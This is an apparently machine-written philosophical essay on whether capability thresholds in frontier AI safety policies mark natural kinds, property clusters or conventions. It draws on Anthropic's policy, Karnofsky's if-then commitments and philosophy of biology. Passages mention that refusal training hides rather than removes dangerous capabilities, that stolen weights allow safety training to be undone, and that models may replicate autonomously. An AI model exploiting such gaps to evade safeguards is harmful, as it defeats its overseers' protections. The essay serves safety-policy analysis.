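# Do capability thresholds in frontier AI safety policies mark natural kinds or property clusters?

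## Capability thresholds and the question of kinds

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which a company's policy, or a law, calls for stronger safeguards. Most thresholds appear in frontier safety policies, the plans that AI developers publish for spotting dangerous capabilities in their most advanced ("frontier") models and responding to them. Companies began to publish these plans in September 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, twelve companies had done so by December 2025, and nine of their plans contained capability thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to describe how they set thresholds, and companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining risk tiers by what models can do.

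Developers may release a model on one side of a capability threshold under ordinary precautions, while a model on the other side may need costly protections or may not be released at all. What do these thresholds divide? Chemists sort matter into elements, and most people think this sorting reflects how matter is, regardless of who does the chemistry. Philosophers call such a grouping a natural kind because it follows divisions in the world, and so supports prediction and explanation. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour also sorts things, but it doesn't follow a division in nature. Capability thresholds could resemble chemical elements, speed limits, or something in between.

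### The if-then structure

The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky, describes the general form of these commitments. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are. Part of the appeal is that people who disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive, or whether they will arrive at all, can agree to the same commitment, since it requires safeguards once a model has the capability and little beyond some testing before then.

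The first threshold in the table in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon of catastrophic potential and to use it. Other developers have much the same concern. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes an emerging consensus on a core threshold in biology. The threshold is based on a threat model, which is a specific account of who could cause what harm with an AI system, and by what steps. Here the worry is that an AI system could give amateur weapon-makers the expert advice they would otherwise lack, so that many more of them could succeed.

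Anthropic's safeguards for models past this line include classifiers (programs that screen conversations for dangerous content), controls on which trusted users may bypass those classifiers, rewards for outsiders who find ways around them, and security against theft of the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests.

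An if-then commitment depends on a test of whether the model has the dangerous capability. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes an experiment that would settle this, but nobody can run it. Determined people without relevant expertise would receive basic equipment, the internet and the model, along with instructions to produce and release a pathogen, and the experimenters would compare their success with that of a group without the model. Developers instead use laboratory tasks with harmless substitutes or, more often, written questions about biology. These tests are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them probably lacks the dangerous capability, but a model that passes may lack it too.

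Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run and use for a decision. One such test would have the model guide an amateur through every step of a safe task as difficult as making the weapon of concern. A pass would leave some doubt because the real world is not a controlled trial, but Karnofsky thinks a developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability and act on it. Developers can also leave a buffer by introducing safeguards when tests suggest that the capability is near. This creates two thresholds, a lower one where precautions begin and a higher one where the danger is supposed to begin, and only the higher one could mark a boundary in nature.

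Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares capability thresholds with thresholds based on training compute and estimated risk. Training compute is easy to measure, but it is a crude guide to danger because small models can be harmful and large ones benign. A limit on estimated risk, of the kind aviation uses, would be the most direct measure, but AI has no comparable record of failures from which to estimate it. Capability is a compromise, an indirect proxy for risk that developers can more or less measure. Developers therefore set thresholds on capabilities partly for convenience.

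### Capability, level and class

People who say that a model has "crossed the threshold" may be referring to any of three things. The first is the capability, which is what the model can do, such as guide a novice through laboratory work. The second is the level, a cutoff on some scale of that capability, which the Anthropic example expresses with the word "significantly". The third is the class of models above the cutoff, which the policy treats alike.

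Temperature is a real quantity, but that doesn't mean every threshold on it marks a natural boundary. The 38-degree line for fever is a round number that doctors find useful. The people above it may have influenza, malaria or an infected tooth, so a doctor who knows only that a patient has a fever does not yet know what to prescribe. By contrast, a line at 100 degrees for water at sea level marks an abrupt change in how the water behaves.

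The same can happen with models. The ability to troubleshoot experiments might be real and yet rise smoothly from one model to the next, with no step where a policy sets its threshold. The models above the threshold might have little else in common, if one got there through broad scientific reasoning and another through narrow training on laboratory protocols. It is also possible that the capability is not a single thing. "Helping to make a biological weapon" may name a bundle of separate skills, and a bundle can still produce something close to a step in outcomes. Suppose a project has ten stages, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds independently with the same probability. If a better adviser raises that probability from 80 to 95 per cent, the chance of finishing the project rises from about 11 per cent to about 60. A modest gain in skill can therefore greatly increase the danger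 without a sudden change in the model.

Some technical definitions make the distinction hard to see. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a machine-learning paper on transferring abilities between models, counts a capability as present in a model $M$ when its average score stays significantly above a baseline $\tau$ and survives small changes of wording:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q,p}\left[m(M; q, p)\right] \geq \tau$$

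Here $m$ is the score on a question $q$ under a prompt $p$. Because the definition includes the threshold $\tau$, asking whether a model has the capability is the same as asking whether it is above the threshold, and whoever picks $\tau$ settles the answer. This is harmless in an experiment, but in a safety policy it can make a decision about acceptable risk look like a measurement.

Anthropic encountered the difference between levels and classes in practice. Its early policy used "AI Safety Level" for both groups of models and groups of safeguards. In October 2024 the company restricted the term to safeguards so that it could match protections to specific capabilities rather than to broad categories of model. In March 2025 it added that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". This counts against tiers that assume a model's abilities in biology and AI research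 advance at the same pace, but it leaves open whether any single threshold marks a real discontinuity in capability.

### What it takes for a model to have a capability

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose that, roughly, a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". Philosophers have analysed human abilities in this conditional form since the early twentieth century. The main task here is to explain what trying could mean for a language model.

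Harding and Sharadin reach their account by rejecting simpler ones. A single success is not enough to establish a capability, because a program that emits random words will occasionally give a correct answer. A single failure does not show much either, because a model that fails under one prompt may succeed under another, just as someone who can tell Ming vases from forgeries still has that skill in a badly lit room. Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners hold that a model has a capability if it succeeds reliably under at least some background conditions, meaning some choice of prompt, settings and tools. They think this view is too permissive, since a model told to output 57 whatever the question would correctly answer 23 plus 34 without doing any addition.

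The "trying" condition excludes such cases without attributing wishes to the model. A model counts as trying to add when its output is best explained as directed at adding. An evaluator can check this by altering the input. Changing 23 to 24 should change the output, but replacing "what is" with "what is the sum of" should not. The model with orders to output 57 fails the first check. On this definition, a model is able to do a task if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds, across the relevant questions, whenever its output is best explained as directed at that task.

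Training a model to refuse requests for weapons advice mostly changes how often it tries to give that advice, not how well it would do if it tried, so a refusal is poor evidence that the model lacks the capability. Similarly, a perfect filter on the model's outputs would leave intact what Harding and Sharadin call the generic ability, although the filtered product would lack the ability in that deployment. Thresholds normally concern the model without its safeguards, because their purpose is to determine when safeguards are needed. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge an awkward case. If training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to try, most of us would say that it had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. They suggest fixing this by requiring that some action practically available to the model would lead to success.

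The account also leaves us to choose how reliably a model must succeed and what counts as part of the model. The reliability required depends on the stakes, since for some harmful capabilities a single success may be cause for concern. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core mathematical function and count everything around it as background, but they call this choice "largely conventional" and would treat a sufficiently elaborate apparatus as making a new model. Some convention is therefore involved before anyone sets a threshold, but it does not follow that capabilities are themselves conventional. Once we have said what counts as the model and what counts as success, whether the model succeeds is a matter of fact.

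Public scores in software engineering show how much these choices matter. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports two results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. The model solved 45.9 per cent with a standard harness (the surrounding software that supplies tools and instructions) and 55.4 per cent with Anthropic's own. If a policy set its threshold at 50 per cent, the same weights would fall below it with the first harness and above it with the second. On the conditional analysis, the better result counts because one good set of conditions suffices, and the worse result reflects weak elicitation, meaning that testers did too little to get the model's best performance. But if the better harness did part of the work itself, the capability may belong to the combination of model and harness. Spending more on a test can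 also raise the score. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that increasing the amount of text a model could process during a task from one million to ten million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25 per cent.

Any single gap between harnesses is limited evidence. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that the direction of the effect depends on the model, and noted that earlier comparisons had not checked whether switching harnesses changes a score more than rerunning the old one does. The size of the problem also varies by test. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), a measure of how similarly different harnesses rank the same models ranged from 0.151 on one benchmark, with a very wide margin of error, to 0.852 on another. The claim that "the model can do X" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the model's version, tools, budget and settings,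 as in the scheme that Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*.

The biological threshold is more complicated still to state, because it concerns what people can do with a model. Harding and Sharadin treat "this user is able to do it using the model" as a separate sort of claim and leave it for other work. The usual measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the other tools they have. Uplift depends on the user, since advice that helps a student a great deal may be useless to a virologist. It also depends on the tools in the comparison, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of baseline an open question. How much harm follows from the uplift depends on everyone else's defences. Karnofsky gives the example of a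 model that is very good at fraud. Early incidents might lead banks to spend more on detection, which would reduce the potential for damage without any change in the model.

### Kind, cluster or convention

A threshold might mark broadly one of three things, a real kind, a property cluster or a convention. If it marks a real kind, the models above the line share some feature that explains much else about them, as the number of protons in an atom explains how an element behaves. If it marks a property cluster, certain abilities tend to occur together, though no single one is required. For example, a model that troubleshoots experiments well will usually also plan them well. Such a group has a recognisable middle and blurred edges. If the threshold is a convention, somebody has divided a continuum because the line has to go somewhere. The voting age is a convention in this sense, since people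 don't suddenly change on their eighteenth birthday, but eighteen is a sensible place for the line and forty would not be. The answer may differ for the capability, the level and the class.

The difference affects what could show a threshold to be wrong. If there is a real boundary, researchers can discover it, and a developer who set the threshold too high has made a factual error. Findings about one model past the boundary would also be a good guide to the next. If the line is conventional, no experiment can locate it. Researchers can measure what happens at each capability level, but someone then has to choose a line and justify it by the burdens it imposes and what it protects. If the threshold marks a cluster, research can find the cluster and its rough extent, but someone must still decide where in its blurred edge precautions begin.

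Karnofsky calls the capability in the "if" of an if-then commitment a tripwire. A good tripwire, by his criteria, is a capability that connects to a plausible threat, might arrive fairly soon, and is described clearly enough to guide a limit eval. The safeguards should be hard enough to need preparation, and without them there should be a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. None of these criteria requires a gap between the models on either side of the tripwire, so a capability that improves gradually could meet them all. Karnofsky also expects "judgment calls about likelihood and risk tolerance" to play a large part. If he is right, a developer who presents a threshold verdict purely as a laboratory finding leaves out the judgments that most need defending.

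### Determinate, contestable, revisable

Whatever capability thresholds mark, they must meet three requirements to do their job. All three would be easier to meet if a threshold marked a real boundary, because assessors could converge on it and critics could point to it. A threshold set by convention has to meet them through wording and procedure.

A threshold is determinate if two competent assessors reach the same verdict on the same model. Phrases like "meaningfully improved assistance", which Karnofsky quotes from an early OpenAI policy, give assessors a poor basis for agreement. This vagueness did little harm while models were weak, because a weak model falls short on any reading, but it begins to matter when a model comes close to the threshold. Anthropic accepts that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold, and that one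 party's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

A threshold is contestable if outsiders can challenge a verdict with evidence. This is a separate demand from determinacy, because a secret test with an exact pass mark would give a determinate answer that outsiders could not dispute. They need access to make a challenge. Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviewers who see the company's risk reports with few redactions and publish their disagreements. The review is required only when a report both has significant redactions and covers a model past the company's threshold for automated research, or when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one.

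A threshold is revisable if a developer can move it for stated reasons without making it meaningless. In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded its threshold for autonomous replication, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running without human help, to a checkpoint that prompts further testing. Anthropic said that such abilities, at the level it had first considered, would not call for the stronger safeguards. This counts as a revision rather than a retreat because others can dispute that reason. By contrast, a threshold that moved up each time a model came near it would never require anyone to do anything.

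## Philosophical accounts of natural kinds applied to thresholds

Philosophers disagree about what makes a grouping natural, and their answers determine what would count as evidence that a capability threshold marks a real division. They developed the main accounts with atoms, species and diseases in mind, so any conclusions about AI models have to be inferred from them.

Most accounts of natural kinds start from the observation that membership in some groups tells us much more than membership in others. A chemist who knows that a sample is gold can infer its density, its hardness and its melting point of 1,337 kelvin. Someone who knows only that a substance is dirt can infer almost nothing, since dirt may be sand, oil or soot, which share little besides being unwanted. Khalidi (2015), in *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks*, uses this contrast to explain projectibility, the degree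 to which we can expect properties found in some members of a group to appear in the others. Projectibility relates one property to another, so "emerald" supports an inference to "green" but not to "oval". It also varies with the number of inferences a group supports and the range of circumstances in which they hold. Electrons support fewer inferences than gold does, but those inferences hold very strictly.

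### Essences

Essentialists explain projectibility by an underlying property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) defines an essence as a property, or set of properties, that is necessary and sufficient for belonging to the kind. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam revived essentialism in the 1970s, and gold is one of Kripke's main examples. A metal that looked exactly like gold would not be gold if its atoms did not have 79 protons. The essence is also supposed to explain why gold's other properties occur together in sample after sample, because the structure of the atom causes them all.

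Kinds of this sort have sharp boundaries. A nucleus with 17 protons is chlorine, one with 18 is argon, and there are no nuclei in between. Some essentialists require every natural kind to have such boundaries, arguing that if one kind shaded smoothly into another, people would have to decide where to draw the line.

An individual can still change kind. When a neutron in a neptunium-239 nucleus turns into a proton, the nucleus becomes plutonium, though it is arguably the same nucleus. A model can likewise cross a threshold when its tools change, as Claude Opus 4.5 would have done if the threshold had been 50 per cent on SWE-bench Pro. Such crossings alone are not evidence against a real boundary.

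A threshold marks an essence only if all the models above it share a property that no model below it has, and that property explains what the models above it can do. No property obviously meets both conditions. Training compute is too crude a guide to danger. The dangerous ability itself doesn't qualify either, because saying that a model "can guide a novice" restates the threshold without explaining why the model passes it.

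The case for essences is also weaker than the example of gold suggests. The philosopher Nathan Salmon showed that arguments about how words like "water" refer do not establish essences without the added premise that being the same substance consists in having the same chemical structure. Chemists have good reason to accept that premise, but AI has no agreed counterpart for what two models must share to be the same in capability. Khalidi points out that even gold's proton number does not produce all its other properties by itself. Many of them also depend on the number of neutrons, and only a few combinations last long enough to take part in chemical reactions. Colour and melting point belong to large collections of atoms under particular conditions, not to single atoms.

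Biological species fit the model much worse. An essential trait would have to occur in every member of a species for as long as the species exists, and in no other species in the history of life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is possible but unlikely given current biology. In 1965, David Hull made the more basic objection that species have vague boundaries, which are incompatible with essences. If every organism either has the essential property or lacks it, each species must have had a first member whose parents did not belong to it, but gradual evolution gives us no reason to place that change at any particular generation.

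An essentialist could allow the essential property to be vague, as being tall is, but would then lose the exact test of membership that made essences attractive. Hull's argument also applies to AI. Developers save many versions of a model during training, and if its ability to guide a novice improves a little from each version to the next, no version stands out as the first to have that ability.

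### Property clusters

In *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, Boyd (1991) accepts that species have vague boundaries but denies that this makes them less natural. He replaces essences with homeostatic property clusters, which are groups of properties that some causal mechanism keeps together. In species that reproduce sexually, for example, interbreeding keeps members alike by spreading genes through the population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses human height to illustrate how such a mechanism limits deviations. Very few people are taller than 2.5 metres, partly because the disorders that cause extreme height often lead to an early death.

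Sometimes neither theory nor method settles whether an individual belongs to such a kind. Boyd argues that biologists should leave these cases unsettled. New species arise through populations intermediate between the old species and the new one, and a definition that assigned every such population to one species or the other would hide the variation on which evolution depends. Vague kinds can therefore be indispensable to induction, because replacing them with exact ones would give biologists a misleading picture of how species form.

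This reply rests on what Boyd calls the accommodation thesis. We can predict and explain successfully only if our categories fit the causal structure of the world, so we can't define categories for those purposes purely by convention. Categories with other purposes need less of this fit. Boyd says the definition of "gene" should contain little convention, while that of "fish fork" can be largely arbitrary. Legal marriage in New York State is a mixture. It requires consent, a psychological notion that matters to explanation, but it also involves fairly arbitrary rules about who counts as properly ordained clergy.

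Capability thresholds resemble the marriage example. A developer uses a threshold both to predict what a class of models could do and to decide when safeguards begin. The prediction has to fit the causes at work, whereas the decision mainly requires a rule that people can apply. Boyd's defence of vagueness helps only with the prediction. A biologist can leave a half-separated population unclassified, but a developer who is about to release a borderline model has to choose its safeguards.

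Slater (2014), in *Natural Kindness*, keeps the property clusters but drops the requirement that a mechanism maintain them. He argues that a mechanism is not enough to keep a cluster stable, because it may itself be unreliable. A thermostat is a homeostatic mechanism, but one with faulty wiring will not keep a room at a steady temperature. Adding a robot to switch the thermostat back on does not solve the problem, because the robot may be unreliable too. Slater also takes up a problem from the philosopher Carl Craver. If two people's liver cells are of one kind because the same kind of mechanism maintains their properties, we need an account of when two mechanisms are of the same kind, which is the question we started with.

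A kind doesn't always need a mechanism to keep its members alike. Two species of fruit fly, *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, look almost identical but don't interbreed. They are alike partly because they share an ancestor, and Slater thinks the likeness persists largely because nothing has disturbed it. He also describes species that natural selection is splitting because individuals at the extremes do better than those in the middle. The cluster may dissolve over thousands of years, but a conservationist or a doctor can still rely on it in the meantime.

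What matters for induction, on this view, is that the cluster is stable, whatever the reason. Slater calls the relevant sort of stability "cliquish". If you see three members of a clique in a shopping centre, the other two are probably there as well, though you can't tell how long they will stay. Let $\phi$ be a cluster of properties, and let $\phi_1$, $\phi_2$ and so on be parts of it that each contain several of the properties. The cluster is cliquishly stable if, for anything $x$, for many such parts, and for every relevant supposition $p$,

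$$p \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; \big[(\phi_1 x \Rightarrow \phi x) \wedge (\phi_2 x \Rightarrow \phi x) \wedge \dots\big]$$

The double arrow means "makes probable", and the boxed arrow means "if this were so, it would still be true that". Having some of the properties must make it probable that a thing has the cluster, and this must remain true if circumstances change, including when one change is added to another. The supposed changes must be consistent with the laws of nature and relevant to the field. A doctor treating a heart attack wants to know whether earlier treatment would have helped, but doesn't need to know how the patient would have fared if humans had evolved differently.

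A cluster can therefore be a natural kind for one science and not for another. Slater denies that this lets scientists define kinds into existence. Once a field has its aims, it is a matter of fact whether certain properties cluster stably enough to serve them, and researchers can get it wrong.

For AI safety, the relevant suppositions would include new prompts, better tools, further training and perhaps a different way of building models. Suppose that skill at troubleshooting experiments goes with skill at planning them only because developers train on similar collections of text. A safety team could infer one skill from the other for a while, but the inference could fail when someone trains a model narrowly on laboratory protocols. Slater's definition does not require an individual model to stay in the kind, so the abilities still form a clique if a model gains them all with one harness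 and loses them all with another.

Ereshefsky and Reydon (2015) object that Boyd's theory excludes many classifications used in successful research programmes and admits some groupings that play no part in science. They want an account that starts from the variety of ways scientists classify. They also hold that some scientific kinds are not projectible, which challenges Slater and Khalidi as well as Boyd.

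Homeostatic property cluster theory wrongly counts some groupings as kinds, including some groupings of AI models. Models from one developer tend to share turns of phrase, ways of refusing and typical mistakes because the developer reuses data and training methods. This mechanism keeps the properties together, so the models look like a homeostatic cluster. But a policy on biological weapons has no reason to base a threshold on these similarities, so a grouping can be natural and still be the wrong one for a threshold.

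Reydon and Ereshefsky have also proposed their own account, called grounded functionality. *Philosophy without natural kinds*, a reply to them, accepts the account as a fruitful approach to scientific classification but not as a general theory, and recommends moving beyond general definitions of "natural kind". That advice suits capability thresholds, because a developer can find out whether abilities occur together, or whether they change abruptly at a threshold, without first defining "natural kind".

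### Causes and conventions

Khalidi also drops the requirement of a homeostatic mechanism, but he requires a kind's properties to be causally related, not just stably correlated. A natural kind has core properties that, under suitable conditions, cause a range of derivative ones, which may cause others in turn. In a network with an arrow from each cause to its effect, a kind is usually a point from which many arrows lead. Some of the causal links have exceptions, so kinds can have fuzzy boundaries. Khalidi borrows a comparison from the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell, who observed that we can still speak of two distinct forests on neighboring hills when a few trees are scattered on the plain between them.

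This account separates kinds from quantities. Mass is a perfectly natural property, but objects with a mass of exactly one kilogram do not form a natural kind, because very little follows from having that mass beyond accelerating at one metre per second squared under a force of one newton. A rich set of effects usually requires a combination of properties. A score of 50 per cent on a biology test might be like a mass of one kilogram, in that it measures a real quantity but nothing in particular changes at that value.

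Khalidi also describes categories in which the properties go together only because someone has decided that they should. He imagines a billionaire who, on a whim, has a factory make identical widgets. The widgets share a weight, a length and a material, but none of these properties leads to the others, and together they lead to nothing else. "Senior citizen" is partly like this where the law sets the age at 65. "Refugee" is different, because refugees have fled hardship or persecution and often face discrimination where they settle, and social scientists study how these experiences are connected.

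A category created by convention can later become causally important. Khalidi's example is "permanent resident", which starts as a legal definition and comes to affect people's lives. Capability thresholds could work the same way. Once a developer applies its policy, the models above a threshold share classifiers, access controls and tighter security. An outsider could then reliably predict a model's protections from its classification, but because the policy would have created that pattern, the prediction would not show that the models were divided before the policy existed.

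Conventionalists think that classifications generally reflect human interests. The weaker version, which goes back to John Locke, holds that science is unlikely to find nature's own divisions even if they exist, and the stronger version holds that there are none. Capability thresholds could be conventional even if both versions are false, since chemists could discover real kinds while safety policies draw lines across a continuum.

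Whether anything belongs to a category is a factual question, even when the category is conventional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Ian Hacking's contrast between two categories with social origins. Paediatricians in Denver introduced "child abuse" in 1961, and investigators found real cases of it. In the 1990s, an extensive British inquiry into "satanic ritual abuse" substantiated none of the allegations. Likewise, people can choose where to put a threshold and still be wrong about whether any model has reached it.

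### Four tests

Khalidi points out in *Natural Categories and Human Kinds* that no category comes with proof that it is genuine. The best guide we have is whether a category is useful in our theories. The accounts suggest four more specific tests, but they differ over which ones a natural kind has to pass.

| Account | Do the properties occur together? | Does a mechanism hold them together? | Do findings project to new members? | Is there a gap or change of behaviour at the line? |
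|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essentialism | Yes | An essence does | Yes | Yes |
| Boyd | Often | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Slater | Reliably enough for the field | Not required | Yes | Not required |
| Khalidi | Yes, as causes and effects | Causes do, but not always a single mechanism | Yes | Not required |

Khalidi insists that the properties we infer from membership in a kind must differ from those we used to pick out the kind. If a policy defines a class of models as those that can help novices, inferring that a model in the class can help novices does not count. To pass the test of projection, a threshold must let us learn something further about a model from the fact that it is above the threshold.

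Whether a threshold marks a natural kind also depends on the purpose of the classification. Magnus, in *Epistemic categories and causal kinds*, argues that "this is a natural kind" is an incomplete thought until we say for which domain of enquiry. The members of any collection are similar in some respect, and one grouping may be more natural than another because it has a wider range of effects, but less natural because those effects occur less reliably. The domain determines which similarities matter. For a capability threshold, the domain would include what people could do with a model, how that could lead to serious harm, and what safeguards would prevent it.

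A real quantity can have an arbitrary cutoff, as body temperature does at 38°C for fever, so evidence for a cluster has to include evidence about the cutoff itself.

### The weapons-assistance threshold

Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons judges a model by how much it could help people with basic technical backgrounds, so the result depends partly on what those people can already do. If universities taught every science student much more laboratory technique, some students might gain less from a given model, and the model could fall below the threshold without any change to its weights. There may therefore be no property of the models themselves that changes at the threshold.

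This alone doesn't make the threshold a mere convention, because a property can be real and still depend on something outside the thing that has it. Whether a dose of poison is lethal depends on the animal that swallows it, but toxicologists can still predict lethal doses well. Khalidi explicitly allows natural kinds to have extrinsic properties of this sort.

The abilities that matter here probably occur together to some extent. A model needs to know the relevant science, plan a procedure, notice what has gone wrong and explain it to a beginner, and broad training on scientific text could improve all of these at once. Such training would be roughly the kind of mechanism Boyd has in mind. But it presumably improves weak models as well as strong ones. It supports a cluster we might call scientific competence, but gives no reason for that cluster to start where an undergraduate would find a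 model useful.

Findings about one capable model may generalize to the next. If a safeguard fails on one model that can coach a novice, for example, developers have reason to distrust it on similar models. But this supports the threshold only if the pattern changes near it. A model just above the threshold seems more likely to resemble a model just below it than to resemble the strongest model available. If so, knowing which side of the threshold a model is on adds little to knowing its score.

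If there is a real boundary, it is most likely in what a person and a model can do together. In the ten-stage project described earlier, the chance of finishing rose steeply but continuously. It could rise more sharply if beginners almost always failed at one particular stage, because help with the other nine would achieve very little until a model could get them past that one. The boundary would then depend on the task and might not match any level of education. If trials found such a stage, developers would have a good reason to rewrite the threshold around it.

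Without evidence of that kind, the threshold looks like a conventional line drawn across a probable cluster. The line is still sensibly placed, because amateurs far outnumber experts. That reason depends on how skill is distributed among people, so it would hold even if ability rose smoothly from one model to the next.

### The automated research threshold

Anthropic's automated research threshold covers AI that could replace its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. It differs from the company's weapons threshold because it concerns AI that helps produce better AI. This process could become self-sustaining at some point, and human skill levels would not determine where that point lies.

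A simple growth model, of a kind that economists use for research and invention, shows what the boundary might be. Let $S$ be the level of a developer's AI software, measured so that doubling $S$ means getting twice as much useful work from the same hardware. Better software does more research, so let the contribution of AI research labour grow as $S^a$, where $a$ is the return to that labour. Researchers also tend to find the easy improvements first. Let the effort needed for each further one per cent improvement grow as $S^b$, where $b$ is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The proportional growth rate $g$ is then

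$$g = \frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = c\,\frac{S^a}{S^b} = c\,S^{a-b}$$

where $c$ stands for everything else that affects progress, such as the supply of chips and the number of human researchers. If $a$ is greater than $b$, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If $a$ is smaller, the AI gets better at research but the remaining problems get harder even faster, so the growth rate falls. If the two are equal, the software grows at a constant percentage rate.

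Each doubling of $S$ multiplies the growth rate by $2^{a-b}$. The values below are illustrations, not estimates, with the first doubling set to one year.

| | $a = 0.6$, $b = 0.5$ | $a = 0.5$, $b = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of each doubling on the growth rate | Multiplies it by 1.07 | Multiplies it by 0.93 |
| Length of the first three doublings | 12, 11.2 and 10.4 months | 12, 12.9 and 13.8 months |
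| Growth rate after ten doublings | Twice the original | Half the original |

In the accelerating case, the equation gives infinitely many doublings within about 15 years. That cannot happen, so something the model leaves out, such as a shortage of chips for experiments, would have to slow progress before then.

The boundary lies where $a$ equals $b$. It passes the test of a change in behaviour, even though there is no gap. As AI takes over more research tasks, $a$ could rise smoothly, just as the temperature of water rises smoothly towards 100 degrees. When it passes $b$, the growth rate stops falling and starts to rise. The equation defines this boundary exactly, but the two sides would look almost the same in data collected close to it. If $a$ exceeds $b$ by only 0.01, each doubling of $S$ raises the growth rate by 0.7 per cent, which would be very hard to detect in the record of AI progress.

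There is also a mechanism in which better models speed up the research that produces better ones. It amplifies changes instead of correcting them, so it isn't homeostatic, and Khalidi's account fits it better than Boyd's. The core property would be that $a$ exceeds $b$, and the derivative properties would include shorter intervals between capability levels and less time to prepare safeguards for each one.

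It is less clear whether the necessary abilities occur together. AI research involves writing code, designing experiments, interpreting results and choosing which questions to pursue. A model could be excellent at the first three but poor at the last, and if people still had to choose the questions, they would limit the pace of research. Projection from one company to another is also uncertain. Two companies probably face similar values of $b$, because they are working on much the same science, but $a$ depends on the hardware and organisation around the model as well as on the model. The same weights could put a company with plenty of spare chips past the boundary and leave another short of it. If there is a natural kind here, its members are whole research operations, so a threshold that classifies models can track it only roughly.

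Either of the two conditions in Anthropic's threshold can also hold without the other. Replacing researchers is another comparison with human skill, and a company could do it while $a$ was still below $b$, in which case progress in its fully automated laboratory would gradually slow. Or $a$ could exceed $b$ while people still did many of the jobs.

"Dramatically" is vague, and an obvious measurable test is whether AI progress is running at twice its earlier pace. This test is a proxy for the boundary because it measures the size of $g$, whereas the boundary depends on how $g$ changes as $S$ rises. In the accelerating case in the table, the research operation is past the boundary from the beginning, but the pace does not double until the software has doubled ten times. The test would therefore miss the boundary for about seven and a half years.

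The test can also give a false alarm. Suppose that, in the slowing case, the company doubles $c$ once by buying chips or adopting a better research tool. Its pace doubles immediately, so it passes the test. But $a$ is still smaller than $b$, so the gain fades, and after ten more doublings of the software the pace is back to what it was before $c$ doubled. Setting the test at three times the earlier pace would make such false alarms rarer but would lengthen the delay in the accelerating case.

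Comparing growth rates at different levels of $S$, with chips and human staff held constant, would give better evidence. On a graph of the logarithm of $g$ against the logarithm of $S$, the slope is $a - b$, and the boundary is where the slope changes sign. But companies tend to expand software, chips and staff together, so the effect of better software is hard to isolate. A doubling in the pace of progress is easier to measure, and it matters whatever its cause because faster progress leaves less time to prepare safeguards. A developer could reasonably act at that point without knowing which side of the boundary it was on.

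## Species pluralism and rival definitions of one threshold

A developer could define the automated research threshold by the pace of AI progress or by whether better software makes progress accelerate, and the same research operation could meet one definition but not the other. Biologists have long had a similar problem with the word "species". They mostly agree on which animals are house mice, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species*, they have over twenty prominent definitions of the word.

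### Why biologists have over twenty definitions

Biologists define species in different ways partly because they specialise. De Queiroz (2005) points out in *A Unified Concept of Species and Its Consequences* that biologists who study hybrids tend to stress barriers to breeding, ecologists stress differences in niche (an organism's place in its environment), and palaeontologists stress shape. Each group favours a definition based on the property it works with. Organisms also differ, so what separates two kinds of bird may not separate two kinds of bacteria. A 1997 review listed 24 named definitions, a third of them proposed in the preceding ten years.

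The philosophical debate mostly concerns three definitions of a species. On the interbreeding definition, which biologists call the biological species concept, a species is a group of organisms that can breed with one another and have fertile offspring. On the phylogenetic definition, it is a group with a unique shared ancestry, and on the ecological definition, it is a group with its own niche.

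American oaks show how these definitions can conflict. In *On the Impossibility of a Monistic Account of Species* (1999), the philosopher John Dupré describes several kinds of oak that seem to have lived side by side for millions of years and remained distinct, even though they exchange significant amounts of genetic material through hybrids. They form one large, varied species under the interbreeding definition but several under the ecological definition, provided each kind has its own niche. The biologist Michael Ghiselin accepts the single large species, but Dupré thinks this only protects the interbreeding definition from the evidence against it.

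Asexual organisms are harder still for that definition, because they don't interbreed at all. Its leading proponent, Ernst Mayr, concluded that strictly speaking they form no species. Most organisms reproduce asexually, so most would belong to no species, even though some asexual kinds are easier to tell apart than some sexual ones. Ring species cause difficulty even among sexual organisms. Neighbouring populations around the ring can interbreed, but those far apart on it cannot, so "can interbreed" does not divide them into separate groups.

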